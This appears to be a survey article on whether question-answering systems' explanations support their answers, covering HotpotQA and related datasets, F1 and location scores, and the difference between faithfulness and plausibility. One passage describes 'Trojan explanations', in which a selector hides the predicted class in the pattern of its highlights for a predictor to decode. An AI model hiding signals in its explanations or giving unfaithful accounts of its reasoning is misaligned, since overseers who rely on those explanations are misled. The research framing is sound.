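# Answer-explanation consistency in question answering: measuring whether a model's explanation supports its answer

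## Multi-hop question answering and its explanations

In question answering, a computer system answers a question asked in ordinary language, usually from a set of source texts. Many systems also return an explanation, which may be sentences from the sources or reasoning in the system's own words. Answer-explanation consistency means that the explanation, if assumed true, supports the answer. Multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from two or more places, are useful for studying this because their explanations have several parts, and omitting just one can leave the answer unsupported.

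The question "What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of?" comes from HotpotQA, a widely used dataset of multi-hop questions. Answering it takes two facts: Ghanzi is a town in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, and the Kalahari covers 900,000 km². *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) shows a typical system's output for this question. The system correctly answered 900,000 km². It selected two sentences as its explanation, one placing Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari and the other giving the area of Ghanzi itself, 117,910 km². The explanation omits the desert's area, so the only area it includes differs from the answer.

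This system copies its answers from the text, so it had evidently found the figure of 900,000 in its paragraphs, but it did not show where. Schuff and colleagues call a sentence that a system uses but leaves out of its explanation a "silent fact", and one that it includes but does not use, such as the sentence about the size of Ghanzi, an "unused fact". The usual design of the time made both easy to produce. One part of the network scored each sentence as relevant or irrelevant, and another picked the start and end of the answer. Training minimised the sum of their errors against human labels, but did not require the two parts to be consistent with each other.

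Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define the task formally. Take a question q and a set of contexts C, where a context can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. The system should return an answer a if C has a subset P = {p₁, …, pₖ}, with k greater than 1, such that

P ⊨ (a answers q),

where ⊨ means "entails". If no such subset exists, the system should report that the question has no answer in C. Putting the members of P in order gives a reasoning chain, and each step along it is a hop. In the explainable version of the task the system has to return the chain as well as the answer. For the Ghanzi question k is 2, and the system returned p₁ and something irrelevant. The definition ties the chain to an answer that the sources really do entail. It leaves open what a system ought to show when its answer is wrong.

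### HotpotQA and two later datasets

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected 112,779 questions from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker saw two paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote a question that needed both. For most questions, one article linked to the other, and the entity connecting them, such as the Kalahari, is called the bridge. The rest are comparison questions, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" The answer is always "yes", "no" or a span, meaning a stretch of words copied from the text.

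The worker then marked the sentences that determine the answer. These are the supporting facts for the correct answer, and researchers use them as the reference explanation when they evaluate a system's own selection. There may be more than two supporting facts. For example, a question about a dead singer's former band has five, spread over both paragraphs.

In the most common test setting the system receives ten paragraphs. Two are the ones the worker saw. The other eight are distractors, which a keyword search pulled from Wikipedia using the question as its query, so they tend to be on related subjects. (A harder setting gives the system the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them, and leaves it to find the right two.)

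Some HotpotQA questions can be answered without the reasoning their writers intended. Yang and colleagues checked 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand and judged that 6% needed only one of the paragraphs and 2% had no answer. But in *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) describe the dataset as largely solvable without multi-hop reasoning. One question, for example, asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A person would first work out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut, but the paragraphs mention only one writer best known for a satirical novel, so a system can find the title without that step. The two estimates are compatible because a question can seem to a person to need two steps even when the supplied paragraphs allow a system to answer it in one. The reference explanation may therefore contain a fact that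 the system did not need.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions built from templates. It adds "evidence triples" that spell out the relation at each hop. For a question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, the dataset lists two supporting sentences and two triples: the 7th Earl's father is the 6th Earl, and the 6th Earl's father is the 5th Earl. A sentence can mention a mother, a title and several dates as well as a father, and the triple shows which part matters.

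MuSiQue, by Trivedi and colleagues, adds about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built from single-hop questions, with filters meant to block shortcuts like the Vonnegut one. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" breaks down into where Giles died (Belfast), which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and what the currency there is (pound sterling). To test a link between two steps, Trivedi and colleagues hid the earlier answer from the later sub-question and discarded the pair if a strong model could still answer it. They also released a larger version that pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each question comes with 20 paragraphs, its decomposition, the intermediate answers and one supporting paragraph per hop. The supporting paragraphs are a coarser reference explanation than HotpotQA's sentences.

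All three datasets are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) presents an explainable system that builds a graph of facts from the text, and tests it on 500 HotpotQA questions. *ConRAG* uses the other two.

### Exact match, precision, recall and F1

Two of the four scores that recur in this literature, exact match and F1, go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions about single paragraphs. Both compare a predicted answer with a human one, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

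Suppose the reference answer is "Firth of Clyde" and the system answers "Firth of Clyde, Scotland". Exact match is 1 if the two strings are the same and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. The other scores count shared words:

- Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference: 3 out of 4, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer: 3 out of 3, or 1.
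- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

Schuff and colleagues came across this example while preparing a user study. They counted the longer answer as correct, so F1 was much closer to their judgement than exact match was.

F1 for explanations is calculated the same way, with sentences in place of words. The Ghanzi system selected two sentences, and one of them is among the two in the reference explanation, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Its answer has an F1 of 1. HotpotQA's leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the answer and explanation comparisons. An explanation F1 of 0.5 seems high when the explanation omits the one number the user asked for. The score is this high because explanation F1 counts each sentence equally and does not depend on the answer the system gave.

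Human annotators also differ in which supporting facts they select. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers redo 1,000 of the questions, then scored the original worker against the closest of the new responses. The original worker's answers had an F1 of 91.4%, but the answer and the complete set of supporting facts both matched exactly on only 52.3% of questions. Yang and colleagues noted that workers agreed less on the facts than on the answers, and suggested that choosing facts is more subjective. A system's explanation can therefore differ from the reference without being a bad one.

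### Kinds of explanation

Supporting facts explain an answer by selecting sentences from the source. Because the sentences are copied word for word, the system cannot invent anything, but it can select the wrong ones. Sentences taken out of a paragraph also often read poorly on their own. When Ye and Durrett (2022) needed example explanations for HotpotQA questions in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, they wrote their own because they found the marked sentences too wordy and sometimes insufficient, with pronouns that referred to something outside the selection.

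In a free-text explanation, the system writes the text itself. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another: a man leaning over a pickup truck is touching it, because leaning over the truck implies touching it. A free-text explanation can supply the connecting step that a list of sentences leaves to the reader, but it can also state things that are not in the source.

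A reasoning trace is the reasoning a language model writes out with its answer, usually step by step. It is also free text, but it reads as working toward an answer, whereas the truck example briefly justifies one.

Written explanations also differ in whether the model produces them before or after the answer, and Ye and Durrett compared both orders. An explanation written first can influence the answer, because a language model generates text a piece at a time and each piece depends on the preceding text. Ye and Durrett had the model always choose its most probable continuation, so when the answer came first, it was fixed before the explanation began, and the explanation could only justify it.

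Whether the model explained before or after answering made some difference to accuracy. On a version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 77.7% correct with no explanations in its prompt, 82.4% when it explained first and 77.2% when it explained afterwards. Three weaker models showed smaller and less regular effects across the study's tasks, so the pattern does not hold generally.

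Explaining first also does not guarantee that the answer follows from the explanation. InstructGPT, another OpenAI model in the study, was asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, which agrees with the paragraphs. It then answered Atzerodt, even though these dates make Johnson older.

### Why the explanation should match a wrong answer

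A good explanation is useful even when the answer is bad, because users do not know in advance which answers are bad, and the explanation is often the quickest way to find out.

In another example from Ye and Durrett's study, the question was "How many chapters does Yōko Shōji's most famous manga have?" The paragraphs supplied with it stated that the chapters of *Seito Shokun!*, the manga in question, filled 24 volumes, and a planted paragraph gave the figure 64 for a different title. InstructGPT wrote that Shōji's most famous manga is *Seito Shokun!*, that it has 64 chapters, and that the answer is 64. The explanation is false, but it does lead to the answer, so the user can see which claim to check against the paragraph about *Seito Shokun!*, where the figure is 24 rather than 64.

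If the system had answered 64 but displayed the correct supporting facts, which contain 24, the user would see that something was wrong and might even correct the answer, but would not learn where the 64 came from. If the explanation had contained no number, as can happen when a system leaves out the sentence it drew on, the user would have had nothing to compare with the answer. In their 2020 paper, Schuff and colleagues therefore ask that an explanation contain all the information the model used and nothing else, whether the answer is right or wrong. HotpotQA's annotations do not allow a direct test of this, because workers marked supporting facts only for the correct answer, which leaves no reference explanation for a wrong answer such as 64.

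However, an explanation that matches the answer helps only users who check it. Ye and Durrett worry that an explanation that fits the answer but misstates the source can persuade users who don't check it to believe a mistake.

### How systems explain their answers in 2026

Many recent systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. A user can inspect the passages, the model's reasoning trace, or both, but an evaluation may still score only the answer. For instance, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) has its model answer MuSiQue questions directly from the paragraphs and scores the short answer by exact match.

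Other systems build the explanation into the procedure. *HyCE-RAG* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to extract entities and their relations from a collection of documents, keeping a pointer from each relation to its source passage. The system then starts from the entities mentioned in a question, spreads confidence scores to connected entities, and assembles the highest-scoring evidence into chains. It separates chains that support an answer from those that may contradict it, and passes both to the language model that writes the answer. The pointers let a reader trace a chain back to the original text. But the chain is still only the model's input, and even with good evidence, a model can give an answer that the evidence doesn't support, as InstructGPT did with the two birth dates.

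The system in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) splits a MuSiQue question into sub-questions, finds evidence for each hop in turn, and has a language model validate each hop before moving on. It takes the number of hops from the question's identifier in the dataset, which questions from real users would not have. Simple rules then reject a proposed answer if it repeats an entity from the question, stops at an intermediate entity, is longer than 15 words, or is of the wrong type, such as a name in reply to "when". Finally, the system accepts the answer only if a language model finds it consistent with the chain of validated hops.

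## What it means for an explanation to be consistent with an answer

Researchers have defined consistency in several ways, and the definitions can disagree about the same output. Three of them matter most for multi-hop questions.

Ye and Durrett call an explanation consistent if a human perceives it as entailing the model's prediction. They rely on human perception because everyday explanations are rarely complete proofs. For example, the birth years 1835 for Atzerodt and 1808 for Johnson show that Johnson was older only if the reader knows that people born earlier are older. Everyone knows this, so the explanation doesn't need to state it. A consistent explanation doesn't have to agree with the source paragraphs, because Ye and Durrett treat that as a separate property, factuality.

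Schuff and colleagues (2020) instead compare the explanation with what the model used. They require an explanation to contain everything the model used and nothing else, which amounts to E = U, where U is the set of facts the model used and E is the set it displayed. Silent facts are in U but not in E, and unused facts are in E but not in U. Some of the facts that systems selected did not mention the entities in the question.

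Readers cannot directly see which facts are silent or unused, because the output shows E but not U. A silent fact is fairly easy to infer when a system copies its answer from a sentence it did not display. It is harder to establish that a fact is unused, because a sentence can influence a neural network's answer without contributing any words to it.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions for reasoning traces. For a question q with evidence D, a model returns an answer a and a trace r made up of steps s₁, …, s_T. The paper distinguishes three links: from the evidence to each step, from the question to the trace, and from the trace to the answer.

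- Local soundness covers the link from evidence to steps. Let ℓ(sₜ) be 1 if step sₜ has the support of D and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise. L is the product of ℓ(sₜ) over all substantive steps, so a single bad step makes L = 0.
- Alignment, A, is 1 if the trace pursues the target that q asks for.
- Closure, C, is 1 if the claims in r, taken as premises, establish a as the conclusion for whatever target the trace pursues.
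- Global sufficiency is G = A × C.

One of their examples, from 2WikiMultiHopQA, is the question of which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. It then answered *Please Give*. Here L and A are 1, but C is 0 because the trace supports *Moonstruck*. Chu and colleagues call any response with L = 1 and G = 0 a case of the "local-global gap".

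Suppose the trace had instead been a search for the director born last and had ended with the conclusion that the film was *Please Give*. The answer would be just as wrong, but closure would now hold and alignment would fail. A reader with the question in mind would not accept that trace as a reason for the answer, so the reader's standard is closer to closure and alignment together than to closure alone.

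### Support, dependence and the reader's view

Closure is a relation between two texts, the trace and the answer, so it holds or fails regardless of which model wrote them. Schuff and colleagues' 2020 requirement concerns how the answer depends on the displayed facts inside the model, which nobody can determine from the text alone. Ye and Durrett's definition adds a human reader, who may miss support that is there.

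An answer can depend on an explanation that does not support it. A system that takes the Vonnegut shortcut finds the satirical novel without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. If it displays only the sentence it used, then E = U, with no silent or unused facts. But that sentence does not show that the person it describes wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*, so it does not support the answer.

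An explanation can support an answer even when it leaves out the fact the system used. For example, if two paragraphs both give the area of the Kalahari, the system may take the figure from one but display the other. The displayed paragraph still supports the answer, although the system did not use it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how an explanation can determine a model's answer without its meaning supporting that answer. They studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor chooses a class from those words alone. However, the selector can choose the class itself and encode it in the pattern of highlights, for instance by marking the start of the text for one class and the end for another. The predictor can then decode the class from the pattern, regardless of what the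 words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

To test whether real highlights could carry such a code, they trained another classifier to guess a model's decision using only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another, compared with 50% for random guessing. They acknowledge that this shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the code, not that the predictors did use it.

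An explanation can also support an answer without anyone recognizing that it does. Schuff et al. (2022) give the example of a perfect explanation in Spanish shown to someone who reads only English.

An explanation is best called consistent with an answer only when it supports that answer. Anyone with the question, the explanation and the answer can check this without access to the model, and an explanation can support a wrong answer as well as a right one. The usual measures approximate support to varying degrees, and some approximate a different property.

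| Measure | What it checks | Relation it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation F1 and joint F1 | Overlap with the human reference | Resemblance to an explanation of the correct answer |
| LocA, the answer-location score | Whether the answer lies inside the selected facts | Support, roughly |
| FARM, the fact-removal score | Whether the answer changes when explanation facts are removed | Dependence |
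| Closure labels | Whether the trace establishes the answer | Support |
| Ye and Durrett's consistency labels | Whether the answer follows, for a human | Support as a reader perceives it |
| Model judges | Whatever their instructions ask for | Usually support, as another model assesses it |
| User studies | Whether people judge answers better with the explanation | The practical effect of perceived support |

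LocA is only a rough guide because an answer can appear in an explanation without following from it. If the Ghanzi system had answered 117,910 km², its explanation would have contained that figure, but as the area of Ghanzi rather than of the desert.

### Correctness, factuality, faithfulness and plausibility

An invented example helps distinguish consistency from four properties that people often confuse with it. The question is "In which country was the author of *Winter Ferry* born?" According to the sources, Ines Varga wrote *Winter Ferry*, was born in Graz, Austria, and grew up in Zagreb, Croatia.

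Consistency does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a question asks in which country a novel's author was born, and the correct answer is Austria. One system explains that Varga wrote the novel and was born in Croatia, and answers Croatia. The answer is wrong and rests on a false premise, but the explanation fully supports it. Another system explains that Varga wrote the novel and grew up in Zagreb, and answers Austria. The answer is correct, but the explanation does not support it.

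Instructions for model judges often make the same separation. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that take both images and text, the judge must accept reasoning that 1 + 1 = 3 as consistent with the answer 3. *FACT-E* (2026) instead defines "CoT-to-answer consistency" (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for a reasoning trace) as a model's confidence that a trace leads to the correct answer. It prompts the model N times and averages the probability of "yes", counting each "no" as zero. An explanation that ends in Croatia should score badly on this measure, even though it fits its answer.

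If the evidence warrants exactly one answer, every step is sound, and the trace is both aligned and closed, the answer must be correct. Chu and colleagues used this to check their annotations, sending back for review any response whose labels showed all three links intact but whose answer was wrong. So when a consistent explanation leads to a wrong answer, the reader can expect to find either an unsound step or a switch to a different target.

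**Factuality.** An explanation can be factually correct and still contradict the answer. Suppose a system explains that Varga wrote *Winter Ferry* and was born in Graz, Austria, and then answers Croatia. Every statement in the explanation matches the sources, so checking the explanation against them would not reveal the contradiction.

**Faithfulness.** Suppose a model answers with the first country the text mentions, which is Austria, and then writes that Varga is the author and was born in Graz, Austria. The answer is correct, and the explanation is factual and consistent with it, but the explanation doesn't describe how the model chose the answer. A faithful explanation would be "Austria is the first country in the text", which gives no reason to think Varga was born there.

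Consistency differs from plausibility. An explanation might describe Varga's childhood in Zagreb and her love of the Croatian coast, then conclude that she was born in Croatia. Many readers would find it convincing, but it does not establish where she was born. The explanation "Varga was born in Graz, and Graz is in Australia" does support the answer Australia, but it would not convince anyone who knows that Graz is in Austria.

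Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers too often conflate faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. One of their examples is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations are likely to become convincing, but nothing in its training ties them to how the other model made those decisions. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

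Schuff and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to show that faithfulness and plausibility are independent. They start with an explanation that is both faithful and plausible, then keep its text the same but replace the system with one that reaches its decisions differently. The explanation is as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful. Its support for the answer would not change either, provided that the new system gives the same answer. So neither support nor plausibility can test faithfulness.

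Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to judge faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation reflected the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. A user's success with a system is not good evidence of faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model decided.

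Ye and Durrett write that their notion of consistency resembles plausibility. Both rely on a human judge, but for consistency the judge decides whether the answer follows from the explanation, which is a narrower question than whether the explanation is convincing.

### Hard cases

#### An explanation that only restates the answer

For the Ghanzi question, the explanation "The desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of has an area of 900,000 km²" only restates the answer. It is consistent with the answer because any statement entails itself, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts the answer.

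In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) treat the system's own answer as the most consistent explanation possible and check whether automatic metrics give it the highest score. They also conclude that consistency alone cannot capture faithfulness or plausibility, because the top-scoring explanation contains very little about anyone's reasoning.

The metrics they tested compare how well an observer guesses the system's answer with and without the explanation:

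gain = accuracy(question and explanation) − accuracy(question alone).

An observer who can already guess the answer from the question gains little from even a good explanation. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the bare answer produced a gain of 9 points for observer models pretrained on general text and 55 points for observers without that training. A small gain can therefore mean that the answer was easy to guess rather than that the explanation failed to support it.

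Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call explanations of this kind vacuous and propose a score that does not reward them. From the question and the answer y they build a vacuous sentence b, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two models to predict the answer, one from b alone (g′) and one from b together with the explanation r (g):

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

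The REV score is positive if the explanation adds information that supports the answer, even if the answer is wrong. It is about zero if the explanation adds nothing, and negative if the explanation supports a different answer. Because REV measures support and new information together, a low score can mean either that the explanation is vacuous or that it is slightly misleading.

Other researchers address explanations that merely restate the answer in their instructions. Chu and colleagues leave out the final-answer line when they assess closure, but their rules, read literally, would still pass a trace whose only step states the answer. *CORA* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, counts a response as inconsistent if the reasoning gives no substantive evidence for the answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), by contrast, the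 judge must answer "yes" even when there is no reasoning, so a model's consistency rate could rise simply because it stopped giving any.

#### An explanation padded with the whole source

For a 2022 study, Schuff and colleagues created an artificial system that gives the correct answer and presents every sentence it received, from ten Wikipedia articles, as the explanation. Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so this explanation supports the answer if the sources do. It would also do well on LocA, since any answer copied from those sentences lies inside the explanation. But it violates the "nothing else" half of the 2020 requirement, unless the model used every sentence.

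Padding an explanation does not make it support a wrong answer in the same way. The full set of paragraphs for the Ghanzi question contains the figure 117,910 but still supports 900,000. A reader might never notice, because the two relevant sentences are surrounded by dozens of others. The support a text provides differs most here from the support a reader perceives, and a limit on length would help the reader more than a stricter notion of entailment.

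#### An explanation that needs unstated knowledge

A system might be asked what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died, and answer "pound sterling" with only the explanation that Giles died in Belfast. The explanation leaves out that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, which uses the pound. A British reader fills this in without noticing, but someone who is unsure whether Belfast is in Northern Ireland or the Republic, where the currency is the euro, can't get from the explanation to the answer.

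Under Ye and Durrett's definition, whether an explanation is consistent with an answer depends on the reader. Chu and colleagues allow inferences that the trace directly implies, but closure fails if the trace omits a premise, even one that appears in the evidence. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to behave safely, uses a judge that awards 0.4 points for logical consistency when the reasoning is both necessary and sufficient for the answer, and a partial score of 0.2 when the answer relies on small leaps or implicit assumptions.

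Implied inferences and missing premises differ in degree. There is still a good case for the strict rule on multi-hop questions, because the missing premise is often one of the hops the question was meant to test. In MuSiQue's breakdown of the Giles question, for example, placing Belfast in Northern Ireland is a separate step.

#### An explanation that supports two answers equally

Suppose a system is asked whether Ann Reed or Joan Marsh is older. It explains that both were born in 1931 and answers Ann Reed. The explanation does not contradict that answer, but it would fit Joan Marsh just as well. It entails neither name, so it is inconsistent by Ye and Durrett's definition. It is also inconsistent under Chu and colleagues' rules, because an unresolved alternative breaks closure and a lack of contradiction is not enough.

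The judge in *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), which trains models to reason about audio, might well accept it. Its instructions allow a "no" only if the reasoning is visibly cut off or reaches a conclusion that disagrees with the answer. A pass from that judge is weaker evidence of support than a closure label.

The same explanation would have supported the answer that the sources do not settle who is older. Chu and colleagues count such an abstention as closed when the trace supports it, even if the trace is wrong that the evidence is insufficient, because they assess that error under local soundness.

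#### An explanation that contradicts itself

If an explanation gives two different birth years for the same person, it cannot all be true. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so a purely formal test would find that the explanation supports any answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a method for auditing transcripts from AI safety tests, avoids this by counting contradictory reasoning as a separate failure. It also lists "perfunctory reasoning", meaning reasoning too thin to have plausibly produced the answer. This category concerns whether the answer depended on the reasoning, as well as whether the reasoning supports it.

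### Consistency across questions and across models

Some researchers use "consistency" for a property that involves more than one question. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg observe that several tests of faithfulness assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for nearly identical questions and answers. They mention earlier work that tests this by shifting the input slightly and checking whether the explanation changes. They note that such tests are hard to apply to text, which can't be changed by equally small amounts.

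How similar a model's explanations are across questions is independent of whether they support its answers. For example, a model could respond to every question comparing two film directors' ages by correctly listing both birth years and then naming the wrong director. Its explanations would be very similar, but none would support its answer.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, use "consistency" to mean agreement between models. They give several models the same reasoning trace and count how often their answers match. Another model first deletes any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, so that the models cannot copy it. On questions that require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, sharing a trace raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, though the models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

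This comes closer to measuring support than similarity across questions does, because it tests whether an explanation leads a new reader to a particular answer. But the readers are language models that are also given the question, so two of them may agree because they share a tendency or background knowledge, rather than because the explanation establishes the answer.

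## Scores computed from a system's output: overlap and answer location

The measures that take the least effort need nothing from a system beyond the answer and list of supporting facts it has already returned, so nobody has to rerun the system or recruit readers. Overlap scores compare this output with the human reference. Location scores check whether the answer appears in the sentences the system displayed, without using the reference.

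### How joint F1 works

Yang and colleagues introduced joint F1 with HotpotQA to penalise systems that do badly at either answering or selecting facts. For each question, they take the precision and recall of the answer (counted in words) and of the supporting facts (counted in sentences), and multiply them:

joint precision = answer precision × fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × fact recall

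joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

A system's score is the average over all questions. Another score, joint exact match, is 1 if the answer and the complete set of facts both match the reference, and 0 otherwise.

In the Ghanzi output, precision and recall are both 1 for the answer and both 0.5 for the facts. Joint precision and joint recall are therefore both 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so is joint F1. The score would have been the same if the system had displayed the desert's area and left out the sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari.

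Joint F1 can differ slightly from the product of answer F1 and explanation F1. Suppose a system answers "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" instead of "Firth of Clyde" (precision 0.75, recall 1) and displays one of two reference sentences and nothing else (precision 1, recall 0.5). Joint precision is 0.75 and joint recall is 0.5, so joint F1 is 0.6, while the product of the two F1 scores is 0.57.

*Compiled Memory* (2026), which tests a method for rewriting a language agent's instructions, defines joint F1 as the product of answer F1 and supporting-fact F1, so its results are not strictly comparable with the leaderboard's. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes all the joint metrics as counting a prediction only if the answer and every supporting fact are correct. That is true of joint exact match, but joint F1 gives partial credit.

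Yang and colleagues' baseline system had a joint F1 of 40.9% on the development questions. The original workers, scored against other workers in the same way as a system, reached 82.6% on a sample. The best of the 24 leaderboard systems that Schuff and colleagues analysed in 2022 reached 76.5%. Some of the gap between that score and 100% is probably due to people disagreeing about which sentences to mark.

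The baseline's exact-match scores also show that its answers and explanations were only loosely connected. It got the answer exactly right on 44.4% of questions, the facts exactly right on 22.0%, and both exactly right on 11.6%. If the two had been unrelated, it would have gotten both right on 9.8%.

Mavi and colleagues describe a ratio called "logical rigor", which is joint exact match divided by answer exact match. It is the share of correctly answered questions for which the system also selected exactly the reference facts. Two baselines scored 30.3% and 7.9%. The ratio is closer to a measure of consistency than joint F1 is, but it excludes every wrong answer and counts any departure from the reference facts as a failure.

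### Three objections

When Schuff and colleagues criticised joint F1 in 2020, nobody had shown that systems with higher scores were more useful to people. Research on HotpotQA had concentrated on raising F1, and Schuff and colleagues knew of only one paper that had also included a human evaluation.

They also objected that joint F1 rewards poor explanations such as the one in the Ghanzi output, which they say has no value to the user. That is slightly too harsh, because the user can learn from the explanation which desert to look up.

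Their remaining objection is that the score penalizes good explanations of wrong answers. If a system wrongly answers that Yōko Shōji's manga has 64 chapters and displays the planted sentence containing that figure, joint F1 is 0 because "64" shares no words with the correct answer.

A joint score of 0 is reasonable for a wrong answer. The objection is stronger against explanation F1, which is supposed to assess the explanation by itself. Schuff and colleagues write that this score will also be 0, but it will be higher if the explanation shares a sentence with the reference, such as one identifying *Seito Shokun!* as Shōji's most famous manga. Even then, the system loses credit for displaying the sentence that reveals its mistake.

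Schuff and colleagues point out that training has the same problem, since it pushes a system towards the reference explanation even when the system's answer differs from the reference answer.

### What overlap can detect

Overlap scores compare an explanation with evidence known to be right, which a pure consistency score does not do. The system that answers 64 and displays the planted sentence may be perfectly consistent, and an evaluator needs the reference or the source to find out that it relied on the wrong manga.

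Some evidence supports using the reference facts this way. When Yang and colleagues gave their baseline only the supporting facts to read, its answer F1 rose from 58.3% to 67.0%. Giving it the two relevant paragraphs in full raised the score to only 63.6%. The supporting facts evidently contained much of what the system needed, with less surrounding text to mislead it.

If a system's answer and facts both match the reference, its explanation is consistent, provided the workers marked enough sentences to support the answer. A very high joint F1 is therefore fairly good evidence of consistency, but a low one is much weaker evidence of inconsistency, because the system may have found a different explanation or explained a wrong answer well.

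Scoring the two tasks together also discourages improving one at the expense of the other. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019), which presents a HotpotQA system, gives this as the purpose of the joint scores. *Compiled Memory* reports the problem with GPT-4o. An early version of its method learned only from how answers were derived. Answer F1 rose, so scoring the answers alone would have shown an improvement, but supporting-fact F1 fell. The revised method learned about both tasks and included an explicit instruction that a better answer with worse supporting facts was not a net gain.

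However, matching the reference does not show that a system reasoned through the question. Mavi and colleagues report an experiment that split HotpotQA questions into their single-hop parts. The systems got at least one part wrong for roughly 50–60% of the questions they answered correctly.

### The answer-location score

In their 2020 paper, Schuff and colleagues proposed a score that needs no reference at all. They designed it for systems that copy their answers from the text, so that each answer has a known position. Let A be the total number of answers, I the number located inside the displayed facts, and O the number located outside them. The answer-location score is

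LocA = (I / A) / (1 + O / A) = I / (A + O).

Suppose 70 of a system's 100 answers are inside its explanations and 30 are outside. LocA is then 70 / (100 + 30), or about 0.54. This is lower than 0.70 because each outside answer counts against the system twice, once by not adding to I and once by adding to O. When every answer is either inside or outside, LocA equals p / (2 − p), where p is the share inside, so it ranks systems in the same order as p.

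The formula makes a difference when some answers are neither inside nor outside. In HotpotQA, a system can copy its answer from an article's title, but titles are never supporting facts, so I + O can be less than A. If 70 answers were inside, 10 outside and 20 in titles, LocA would be 70 / 110, or about 0.64. A title answer lowers the score less than an answer from a sentence the system did not display. Such answers seem to be common. For the existing system that Schuff and colleagues tested, 67.5% of answers were inside, 11.6% were outside, and about 21% were neither.

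For their 2022 study, Schuff and colleagues had the outputs of leaderboard systems but not the positions of the answers, so they checked whether the answer string appeared anywhere in the displayed sentences. This check works for any system, including one that writes its own answers. It can also find many answers taken from an article's title, because the article's first sentence usually repeats the title.

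The change also affects what the score measures. If a system copies the Kalahari's area from one paragraph but displays another that also gives it, the answer counts as outside the displayed paragraph under the 2020 score but inside it under string matching. The 2020 score is therefore closer to a test of whether the answer depends on the explanation, while string matching is closer to a test of whether the explanation supports the answer. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

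String matching can also miss answers that came from the explanation. *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension* (2021) describes a pipeline that selects sentences as the explanation, then takes its answer only from them. If they do not contain an answer, it adds the next most relevant sentence and tries again. Every answer should therefore be in the selected sentences, but the system's string-matching LocA in the 2022 study was only 0.77. Some of the shortfall probably comes from differences in spacing, punctuation or the handling of titles.

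### What an answer's location does not show

LocA would count the answer 117,910 km² as inside the Ghanzi explanation, although that is Ghanzi's area, not the desert's. Joint F1 would be 0.25 rather than 0 because the answer shares "km²" with the correct one. The explanation supports neither 900,000 nor 117,910 as the desert's area. LocA gives the better score to the wrong answer, while joint F1 gives it to the correct one for reasons unrelated to support.

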